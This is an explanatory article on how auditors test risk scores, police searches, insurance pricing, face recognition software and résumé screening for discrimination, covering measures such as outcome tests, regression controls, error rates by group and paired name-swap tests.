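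In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When base rates differ, no score can equalise the PPV and both error rates unless it never flags anyone wrongly. Raising the cut-off for higher risk, which some critics thought ProPublica had set too low, does not remove the gap in error rates. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

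Which measure matters depends largely on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty. If a higher-risk score added 30 days in jail, then at the error rates ProPublica reported, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than comparable white defendants (30 × 0.214). That is a harm, even though differences in base rates could produce it without the software using race. If a higher-risk score instead brought help, such as a place on a support programme, the same gap would favour Black defendants.

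### Comparing how decisions turned out

Northpointe's measure resembles an older method, the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for lending. An auditor compares how often borrowers in each group repaid their loans. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank probably demanded more of them before it would lend. In police searches, a lower rate suggests discrimination, because officers who find drugs or weapons less often when they search Black drivers were probably searching them on weaker grounds. The test appeals to outside auditors because they do not need to know everything the loan officer or the police officer knew.

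Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give a simple case in which the method fails. Most drivers of both races have a 1% chance of carrying contraband. Among the rest, white drivers have a 75% chance and Black drivers a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell these drivers from the majority. The officers ignore race and search anyone whose chance is at least 10%.

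Suppose police officers search any driver they stop who has at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband, regardless of race. They stop 1,000 white drivers and 1,000 Black drivers, and 40 in each group meet that standard. Officers find contraband on 30 of the 40 white drivers they search (75%) and 20 of the 40 Black drivers (50%). An auditor who compared only these success rates would wrongly conclude that officers needed less evidence to search a Black driver.

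The error comes from using an average to measure a threshold. Discrimination, in this sense, means requiring less evidence to search one group, so it concerns the drivers whom officers only just decided to search. The success rate averages over everyone they searched, including people far above the threshold. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. It can also mislead in the other direction. If officers had searched white drivers only when the chance of success was at least 45%, but Black drivers when it was at least 2%, they would have searched the same people in this example and produced the same records.

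Simoiu and colleagues also found what appears to be a real case, in data on 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. Police in Raleigh searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers, so the outcome test suggests discrimination against white people. But stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband, and about half of such searches find contraband. These searches can raise the overall success rate for Black drivers even if police search many other Black drivers on thin evidence.

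The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the bar for a search, and put it at a 6% chance of contraband for Black drivers in Raleigh and 9% for white drivers. Their explanation is plausible, but the estimates depend on the shape they assumed for the distribution of risk in each group. Different combinations of distribution and bar can produce the same search and success rates.

Gaebler and Goel (2024) propose a simpler safeguard in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. They infer discrimination against a group only when officers searched its members more often and also found contraband on them less often. The auditor does not need to know whether the group carries contraband more or less often than others do. If it carries contraband less often, a single threshold of suspicion would lead to fewer searches of its members, so more searches imply a lower threshold.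 If it carries contraband more often, a single threshold would lead to a higher success rate, so a lower success rate implies a lower threshold.

Gaebler and Goel applied this test to 2.8 million stops made by 56 California police agencies in 2022. The results suggested discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and were inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The outcome test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which contradicts most research on police searches.

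The proof assumes that as estimated risk rises, the share of people at that risk level who belong to a given group either keeps rising or keeps falling. The drivers in the earlier example violate this assumption, because everyone with a 50% chance is Black and everyone with a 75% chance is white. If 60 of the 1,000 Black drivers were likely carriers instead of 40, officers applying a single 10% bar would search 6% of Black drivers and 4% of white drivers, with success rates of 50% and 75%. The higher search rate and lower success rate for Black drivers would both wrongly suggest discrimination.

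That example is artificial. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on loans, bail, law school admissions and police searches, although they had to estimate the risks from incomplete records. In simulations built on those data, the combined test was nearly always correct when it was conclusive.

When the test is inconclusive, an auditor learns little from it. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which uses the test to study who gets papers accepted in peer review, treats agreement between the two comparisons as sufficient evidence that one group faces a higher bar, but does not treat disagreement as evidence that the bars are equal.

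### What to control for

An auditor can also control for relevant differences between people, usually with a regression. The regression estimates the gap in outcomes that remains between people who match on the variables the auditor chose, so the result depends heavily on that choice.

Suppose a company promotes half the employees who have a high-school diploma and none of those without one. Of 100 white employees, 60 have a diploma and 30 get promoted. Of 100 Black employees, 30 have a diploma and 15 get promoted. The selection rates are 30% and 15%, an impact ratio of 0.5. But among employees with a diploma, both rates are 50%, so the gap disappears when the auditor controls for education.

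Suppose an employer requires a diploma for promotion, and its Black employees are less likely to have one. If the job requires what the diploma certifies, an auditor comparing promotion rates by race should control for the diploma. Leaving it out produces a gap that the job's requirements explain, an error called omitted-variable bias. But if the diploma has nothing to do with the job, controlling for it hides the effect of the rule that keeps Black employees from promotion, an error called included-variable bias. The promotion records are identical in both cases, so the auditor has to learn about the job to know which comparison to trust.

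The example follows a real case. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which established disparate impact in US law, the Supreme Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, use the case to argue that the usual practice of controlling for every available variable suits claims of disparate treatment but not disparate impact. This practice can fail even for disparate treatment. When US lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, known as redlining, an auditor who controlled for neighbourhood would have found no racial gap, because the lenders were using neighbourhood to exclude by race.

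Jung and colleagues measured how much the choice of controls matters, using 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. With no controls, the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white ones. Controlling for every recorded detail of the stop reduced that ratio to about 1.2.

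Their own method controls only for the chance that the person was carrying a weapon. They estimated that chance from everything in the records and compared how often officers frisked people of different races who had the same estimated chance. The gap was substantially larger than the one they found with all the controls. Officers may frisk because of details that do little to predict whether someone has a weapon, and controlling for those details treats their use as justified.

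In a simulation modelled on the New York data, researchers invented stops in which race played no part in the decision to frisk. The regression with all the controls showed almost no gap, which is the correct result for a test of disparate treatment. But among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for white ones. The frisks did not track risk well, and the excess frisks fell mostly on minorities, which a test for disparate impact should detect.

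This method still can't account for what the officer saw but didn't write down, such as an evasive answer, which may be a good reason to frisk. Jung and colleagues therefore calculated how their results would change if an unrecorded factor affected both the decision to frisk and the chance of finding a weapon. The gap appeared to remain even when they assumed a fairly strong factor of this kind. The auditor has to judge how strong a factor is plausible, because the data don't record it.

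Controlling for sensible variables can still give a misleading result if they are measured too coarsely. ProPublica ran a regression on COMPAS scores and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score, after controlling for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and sex. But it sorted ages into only three bands, so it treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If scores fall steadily with age, and Black defendants within a band were younger on average, the estimated effect of race would include part of the effect of age.

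### Missing people and mismeasured outcomes

An auditor can choose the right controls and still reach the wrong conclusion because of which people the records include. Suppose police stop 100 white drivers, all on good grounds, and search 40 of them. They stop 100 Black drivers on equally good grounds and also search 40, but they stop another 100 Black drivers for no good reason and search 10. The records show a search rate of 40% for white drivers and 25% for Black drivers. An auditor would think police were lenient towards Black drivers, but the rate is lower only because the unjustified stops added many people whom officers had little reason to search. The records don't include drivers whom police did not stop, so the auditor can't correct for this from them alone.

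The people who prepare a dataset can introduce a similar problem. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had made such a mistake in its files on two-year reoffending, which many researchers have since reused. ProPublica left out people it could not follow for a full two years, unless they had already reoffended.

For example, if 80 of 200 people with complete records reoffended, the base rate is 40%. If another 100 people have only one year of records and 25 of them have already reoffended, adding those 25 and dropping the other 75 raises the apparent base rate to about 47%. The PPV rises too, because the added people are all reoffenders. The error rates change much less, because the false positive rate is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the false negative rate only among those who did. So the mistake leaves ProPublica's main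 finding largely intact, but its base rates of 51% and 39% are too high.

A decision often determines whose outcomes can be observed. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and police learn whether people are carrying weapons only if they search them. Sweden's benefits agency avoided this problem by investigating a random sample of claimants regardless of what its model predicted, but few organisations collect such a sample.

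The recorded outcome may also be a poor measure of what matters. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but ProPublica and Northpointe both measured arrests. If police watch one group more closely, they will catch more of its offenders. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people behave identically and a program treats them identically. In each group, 400 people reoffend, and the program flags 260 of them, along with 150 of the 600 who do not. Police arrest half the reoffenders in group A and three-quarters of those in group B.

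| | Truth, both groups | Group A, by arrests | Group B, by arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 35% | 31% |
| PPV | 63% | 32% | 48% |

An auditor using arrest data would think the program was too harsh on group A, because fewer of the people it flagged in that group seemed to reoffend. If the developer then adjusted the program to fit the arrest data better, it would flag more people in group B, which is more heavily policed, and the auditor would see this as an improvement.

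Some of the difference in base rates that underlies the COMPAS dispute might come from policing. ProPublica quoted researchers who had raised this possibility for another risk score, but neither side's figures can show how much policing contributed.

Some outcomes are easier to trust than others. Gaebler and Goel think police probably record accurately whether a search found contraband. In hiring, the outcome is often a manager's rating, which may reflect the same prejudice the auditor is looking for. *Black-Box Testing and Auditing of Bias in ADM Systems* (2024), a guide to choosing tests for automated decisions, lists the need for known correct answers as one limit on which tests an auditor can use.

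### Rankings that the auditor cannot query

*Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) presents Condor, a statistical test that doesn't use outcomes. It is for passive observation, where an auditor has a ranked list of people, such as job candidates, but can't send new inputs to the system that ranked them. The auditor needs each person's position, protected attributes and task-relevant features, such as experience and test scores. Condor tests whether position still depends on the protected attributes after accounting for the features.

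Condor calculates how similar each pair of people is in features, protected attributes and rank. It then removes the part of the similarity in rank, and in protected attributes, that the features can predict. If the pairs that remain far apart in rank also tend to differ in, say, sex, then sex is related to rank in a way that the features don't explain. Condor scores the strength of this relationship from 0 to 1. Because it works with similarities, it can detect nonlinear relationships that an ordinary regression might miss.

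The same score can mean different things in different datasets, so the auditor needs a baseline for comparison. A second program randomly assigns each person a new value for the protected attribute, using only their features to set the probabilities. If a woman's features are typical of a group that is 70% female, the program labels her female with a probability of 70%. The auditor repeats this 1,000 times and recalculates the score each time. If fewer than 5% of the simulated datasets have a score as high as the real one, the auditor concludes that the protected attribute is related to rank beyond what the features explain.

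Ferrara and colleagues also run a simpler test of whether rank is related to the protected attribute, before accounting for any features.

| | No relationship once features are accounted for | A relationship remains |
|---|---|---|
| No relationship overall | No influence | Impossible under the assumptions |
| A relationship overall | Indirect influence, through the features | Direct influence |

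Condor usually gave the right answer in tests where the researchers had built the rankings and so knew how much the protected attributes counted. When they replaced the protected attribute with random noise, Condor correctly found no relationship, while two of the three rival methods reported one.

But to call a remaining relationship "direct influence", the auditor has to assume that the ranking system used no relevant information beyond the listed features, that the ranking did not affect the features, and that nothing else caused the protected attributes. The last two assumptions are often reasonable, but the first is hard for an outsider to justify. If an employer also ranked candidates on a typing test that is missing from the file, and men and women scored differently on it, Condor would report a direct influence of sex.

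Ferrara and colleagues ran Condor on five public datasets, using an existing field in each as the ranking. Most protected attributes showed no influence, but race showed a direct influence in a dataset of 48,842 people ranked by income. No single system decides who earns a high income, and the dataset's twelve features leave out much that affects it, such as family wealth. Missing variables could therefore also explain Condor's result.

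Condor also cannot determine whether a feature the auditor lists as task-relevant is actually needed for the task. If an auditor of Duke Power had listed the diploma as task-relevant, Condor could have found only an indirect influence of race, and the auditor would still have had to ask whether the job needed a diploma. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) offers an alternative for auditors who know how each candidate turned out but not which features the system used. It checks whether swapping lower-ranked candidates from one group with higher-ranked candidates from another would systematically improve the results. Auditors using this test again need outcomes that are not themselves biased, although they no longer have to list the features.

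### When a gap is reason enough to ask

A fair reply to all these objections is that whoever runs the system usually has the missing facts. The employer knows whether there was a typing test and what the job requires. If an unexplained gap doesn't count as evidence until an outsider has ruled out every innocent explanation, the organisation that discloses least is the safest from criticism. A gap can therefore justify investigating an organisation, or requiring it to explain, without proving discrimination. US disparate-impact law already works this way, and some European rulings have also shifted the burden of proof. In the published version of their paper, Gaebler and Goel (2025) add that a result from their test can support claims of both disparate treatment and disparate impact, though it can't distinguish intentional from unintentional discrimination.

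Chouldechova's equation limits this reply. When base rates differ, almost every system will look unequal on some measure, so a rule that let any gap shift the burden would shift it onto nearly everyone. Regulators therefore have to choose in advance which measure to use and how large a gap to accept.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) examines car insurance prices in Illinois. After controls for risk and geography, people in mostly minority zip codes paid $34 to $158 a year more than people in white zip codes at all 34 insurers. The usual regression tests would have flagged none of the insurers, partly because the tests' margins of error are wrong for software that always gives the same price for the same inputs. The paper proposes that an insurer should pass only if there is positive evidence that the gap is small. For example, a regulator might set a tolerance of $10 a year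 and require the whole margin of error to fall within it. An insurer with too little data to show this would not pass, whereas under the usual tests a lack of data makes an insurer more likely to pass.

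## Measuring errors by group on test sets with known answers

ProPublica could count arrests, but it could not know who had reoffended. The truth is easier to establish with face recognition. An auditor who photographs the same volunteer twice knows both pictures show one person. An auditor of speech recognition can likewise record people reading a text and count the words the software gets wrong.

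The auditor collects inputs with known answers from people in known groups, runs them through the system and compares the error rates. Black-box access is enough, and the auditor can recruit plenty of people from groups that are rare in ordinary records. The results show how well the system works for each group but not why error rates differ, since photographs of different people vary in many ways besides race or sex.

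### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of this kind, tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing set of test faces and 86.2% of another, so a program could fail on most of the darker-skinned women in either set and still get a good overall score.

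Buolamwini and Gebru built their own test set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which describes how skin reacts to the sun. The researchers called the first three types lighter and the other three darker. They judged sex from names, titles and appearance. Each of the four combinations of sex and skin group made up between 21% and 30% of the set.

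| Error rate | All faces, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so two of the programs were not far from chance on darker-skinned women's faces.

The last column comes from *Actionable Auditing* (2019), a follow-up audit in which Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through newer versions of the companies' systems. All three had improved. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. Public criticism probably pushed the first three companies to act, although five companies are too few to be sure. The second audit reused the same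 faces, so it can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to other women.

Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from recognising them, so these error rates don't measure how often a police search will pick out the wrong person.

### Why one threshold gives different error rates

A face recognition program compares two photographs and produces a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the program reports a match if the score reaches it. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the program reports as matches. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the program to miss more true ones.

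Operators usually apply one threshold to everyone. The table illustrates what can happen with invented results for a million comparisons between photographs of different people. In this example, the program tends to give higher scores to pairs from group B than to pairs from group A.

| Threshold | Group A (800,000 comparisons) | Group B (200,000 comparisons) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 false matches (1 in 40,000) | 80 false matches (1 in 2,500) | 100 false matches (1 in 10,000) |
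| 0.90 | 2 false matches (1 in 400,000) | 20 false matches (1 in 10,000) | 22 false matches (about 1 in 45,000) |

An operator who wants no more than one false match in 10,000 would pick a threshold of 0.80 based on the last column. At that threshold, group B's false match rate would be four times the target and 16 times group A's. Raising the threshold to 0.90 brings group B's rate down to the target, but the program will miss more true matches in both groups.

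The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has tested face recognition programs for such differences for years, and reported in 2019 that most of them had different error rates for different groups. Its current tests, described in *FRTE Demographics*, compare good frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each program's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000.

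NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, reports that one program from the company Innovatrics had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. NIST has no detailed records of ethnicity, so it uses country of birth instead. It attributes the differences to training data that lacks diversity and to developers not training their programs to equalise false matches.

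Even a tiny false match rate matters when a program compares one face with a whole database. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is:

False positive rate of a search = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

where N is the number of photographs in the database. NIST gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, about 1 honest visitor in 2,000 sets off an alarm, which means five false alarms a day if 10,000 people visit. If the false match rate for some group were 1 in 10,000 instead, about 1 in 20 of its honest members would set off an alarm.

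Some programs don't search by making a separate comparison with each database entry, so NIST also tests searches directly. It used a database of about 350,000 people from four regions and set the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for eastern European women who were not in the database returned a false match. With one program, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high. The database held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 eastern European women, which gave more chances for a false match with an East Asian woman, but the rate was still about 60 times as high after adjusting for this. With another program, no group's rate was more than three times that of eastern European women. A buyer therefore has to check the results for the particular program. NIST advises setting the threshold to suit whichever group has the most false positives.

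### Tests of British police searches

UK police forces compare images of suspects with about 19 million photographs of people taken into custody. They make around 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, had the National Physical Laboratory test the matching software, made by Cognitec, and published the results in December 2025.

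The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The database held about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph it had added to the database, and 3,914 for volunteers who were not in it. In the second kind of search, any candidate the software returns is wrong.

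| Searches that returned a false candidate | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
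| *Right person found, all groups* | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no false candidates, but it found only 87% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, compared with 91% of the white and 98% of the Asian volunteers. At 0.80, it found nearly everyone in every group, but it returned false candidates more often for some groups than for others.

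At that setting, searches for Black women returned a false candidate almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. This ratio is imprecise because the laboratory ran roughly 800 searches for white women who were not in the database, so a rate of 0.1% means about one false candidate, and one more would have halved the ratio. The gap is not in doubt, because the standard error for Black women was 2.6 percentage points, which puts their true rate between about 5% and 15%. At a setting of 0.70, the ratio falls to about five, but the gap grows to 57 percentage points.

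These errors put people already in the database at risk, because police may come to treat them as suspects. A false candidate usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search image, so each group's risk also depends on whom the police are looking for. If police searched equally for all six groups with a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4%. If the searches instead followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, Black women would make up 9% and white men 29%.

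The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), this software made no mistakes for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on the software's own scale. Gaps between groups appeared outside that range. At a much stricter threshold, it found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black volunteers.

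If a test finds no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n. Roughly 590 searches for Black women who were not in the database produced no false positives, so the true false positive rate for Black women could be as high as 0.5%. It could be even higher, because the searches used repeated photographs of only 60 women and so were not independent.

A small number of errors can also affect whether a system passes. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of live street cameras, judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55. Only three volunteers had set off false alerts at that threshold, too few for any difference between groups to be statistically significant. At 50 the differences were significant, and the worst-affected group had more than one false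 alert per 1,000 people passing, so the software failed. Even at 55, it would be harder for the software to pass a rule like the one proposed for Illinois car insurers, which requires positive evidence that the gap between groups is small.

### Whether the test resembles real use

The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, but police often search with images from CCTV, dashcams or doorbells. Poor images make any program miss more true matches, and NIST points out that this can affect groups unequally, for instance when a camera underexposes darker skin. The laboratory filmed its street test on sunny days, but the share of people correctly recognised still ranged from 84% to 93% depending on the place and date. This range was slightly wider than the variation between demographic groups.

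Critics have made the same complaint about NIST's portraits. NIST accepts that it lacks images with every kind of defect, but replies that false matches differ between groups even when the photographs are good. That is a fair answer to those who blame the gaps on bad cameras, but a police force can't use it to predict how large the gaps will be with its own images, and NIST says that poor quality may widen or narrow them, depending on the program.

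The police database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, and with many programs the false positive rate rises with the number of photographs. The British results therefore don't measure the error rates of real police searches.

The test also applies to only one version of the software. The police use a version that Cognitec released in 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the company has updated the software several times since.

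### Tuning to the test

If a test set is public, a vendor can train its software on the faces in it, or release whichever version scores best on them. The error rates would fall without the software getting better at recognising other people. An auditor who sees only the new scores can't tell this apart from real progress.

One remedy is to keep the images secret. Vendors submit their software to NIST, which runs it on images they never see, as Grother (2026) explains in *Face Recognition*. Vendors can still submit new versions and learn from the published scores, but the scores help them much less than the images would. Another remedy is to collect new faces for each round, which costs more. The National Physical Laboratory has instead used the same 401 volunteers since 2022, which makes its results easy to compare but gives the choice of those volunteers more and more influence over which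 software the police buy. Neither remedy helps against a system that behaves differently when it is being tested.

### What operators do with the results

The public can learn little from a table of error rates by threshold unless the police disclose which threshold they use. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold to reduce it. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The two percentages don't show how many of the lost leads would have been correct and how many false.

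The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. But according to the Home Office's summary, at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 9.9% of searches for Black women not in the database returned a false candidate. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known about the problem. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

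The Home Office's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match, and that police treat a match as a lead and not as evidence. The laboratory did not test those checks. The checks could remove most of the false candidates, but Grother warns that people find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces, especially when tired, untrained or short of time. By November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

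## Changing one attribute and comparing the answers

A test set of photographs can show that a program fails more often for one group, but not why. Text is easier to control. In a paired test, an auditor takes a résumé, changes only the name at the top and sends both versions to the same system. If the answers differ consistently over many pairs, the name must be the reason, because nothing else changed.

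### From the post to the prompt

Economists used invented résumés to test human employers long before anyone used them to test software. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each one a name common among either white or Black Americans. About 1 in 10 résumés with white names led to a callback, compared with about 1 in 15 with Black names. Using résumés also avoided the need to match people's manner and appearance, as the housing audits had to do with their visitors.

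Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer several different résumés, because an employer would have noticed the same one under two names, and relied on randomization to even out the differences. Kline, Rose and Walters did much the same with 83,000 applications in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by about two percentage points, and a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. Men and women heard back about equally often on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

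If a language model handles each query separately, an auditor can submit the same résumé twice, changing only one attribute, without the first query affecting the second answer. This makes the test much more sensitive. It also isolates the software's effect, whereas an employer's failure to reply may be due to a screening program, a recruiter or both.

### Counting the pairs that split

Suppose an auditor sends each of 1,000 résumés to a screening program twice, once with a white name (version A) and once with a Black name (version B).

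| | B advances | B does not advance |
|---|---|---|
| A advances | 460 | 40 |
| A does not advance | 20 | 480 |

In 940 pairs both versions got the same answer, so those pairs say nothing about which name the program prefers. The evidence is in the other 60. If the name made no difference, each of those 60 pairs would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

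McNemar's statistic = (pairs favouring A − pairs favouring B)² ÷ (pairs favouring A + pairs favouring B)

Here it is 20² ÷ 60, or about 6.7. Chance alone would produce a value that large about one time in 100.

An auditor who ignored the pairing would see 500 of 1,000 résumés advance with white names and 480 of 1,000 with Black names. An ordinary z-test on those totals gives a z of about 0.9, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than one time in three. This test treats the totals as coming from two separate sets of 1,000 applicants, who would differ in experience and much else. The paired test removes that variation by comparing each résumé only with itself under the other name.

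The effect in this example is real but small. The impact ratio is 0.96, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. But that rule is a guide to disparate impact, and someone who lost an interview because of their name has a complaint even if few others did.

### Themis and causal discrimination

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, treated discrimination as a fault that software engineers can test for automatically, like any other bug. They call software causally fair with respect to race if changing an applicant's race never changes the output, for any possible input. Their program, Themis, measures how far a system falls short of this:

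Causal discrimination score = inputs whose output changes when the attribute changes ÷ all inputs

In the résumé example, the causal score is 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6%, but the selection rates differ by only 2 percentage points because 40 of the changes favoured one name and 20 favoured the other. If 30 pairs had favoured each name, the selection rates would have been equal and McNemar's statistic would have been zero, but 6% of applicants would still have had a decision that depended on their name. McNemar's test checks whether one group does worse overall, whereas the causal score counts everyone whose answer changes.

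A tester gives Themis the software, a list of the fields it accepts with their possible values, and an acceptable margin of error. Themis generates a random applicant and runs the software. It then changes the attribute being tested, such as race, trying each other value until the output changes or it has tried them all. It repeats this with new applicants until the margin of error on the score is small enough. For a score of about 6%, a margin of plus or minus one percentage point takes roughly 2,200 applicants. The tester doesn't need to know the right decision for any applicant, because the test only checks whether two outputs match. Themis can also test combinations of attributes. Adding an attribute to a combination can never lower the score, so once Themis finds too much discrimination on race, it can skip race with age, race with sex and so on.

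Galhotra and colleagues ran this test on 20 versions of software for financial decisions. Other researchers had designed 12 of these to avoid discrimination on race or sex, but some of the 12 still discriminated. In the worst case, the software discriminated for 98% of the inputs in one part of the range.

Because Themis generates its applicants at random, some of them could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The score is therefore a share of possible inputs, not of customers. A tester can supply a realistic set of applicants instead. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of such tools, describes successors that search for inputs whose answers change rather than generating inputs at random. It reports that one found 3.72 times as many of these inputs as Themis on 12 benchmarks. Route Fifty reported that Themis, at its release, worked only with simple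 inputs such as numbers. Language models accept ordinary text, so an auditor can run the same kind of test on them by editing a résumé.

### When the same résumé gets different answers

Themis assumes that software always gives the same output for the same input. Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm also gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts.

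Galhotra and colleagues use an example to show how this can mislead an auditor. They imagine a lender whose customers are either green or purple. It approves the 30% of green applicants with the most savings, and 30% of purple applicants at random. Approval rates are equal, but the lender treats the groups differently. If an auditor sends each application once as green and once as purple, the answer changes 42% of the time (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3). But if the lender makes a new random decision for every purple application it receives, sending the same one twice also changes the answer 42% of the time. The auditor therefore needs to repeat unchanged applications as a control. Here the control would show how the lender treats the groups differently, because repeated green applications always get the same answer and repeated purple ones often don't.

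An online post from June 2026 described changing the name on a résumé from Jennifer to Jeff to see whether an AI model would treat it differently. One comparison like this proves very little. Suppose a model gives a certain résumé 6, 7 or 8 out of 10, with equal probability, whatever the name. If 900 people each compare the two names once, about 300 will see Jeff score higher, which looks like sexism against women, and about 300 will see Jennifer score higher. People who get a striking result are also the most likely to post it.

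If an auditor ran each version 50 times, the two averages in this example would rarely differ by more than about 0.3 points by chance. A gap of a full point would then be convincing, but only for that résumé and that job. To say anything about the model in general, the auditor needs many different résumés. The number depends on how much the answers vary and the smallest gap that matters.

### What audits of language models have found

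The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) summarises an early large audit by Wilson and Caliskan, in which three language models ranked résumés by how closely their text matched a job description. Names associated with Black people came out ahead less than 10% of the time, according to Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*. The models generally ranked men higher, but Black men did worst. This result is still widely known, but it is two years old and comes from models that compared texts, and audits of chatbots that write an assessment have mostly found something different.

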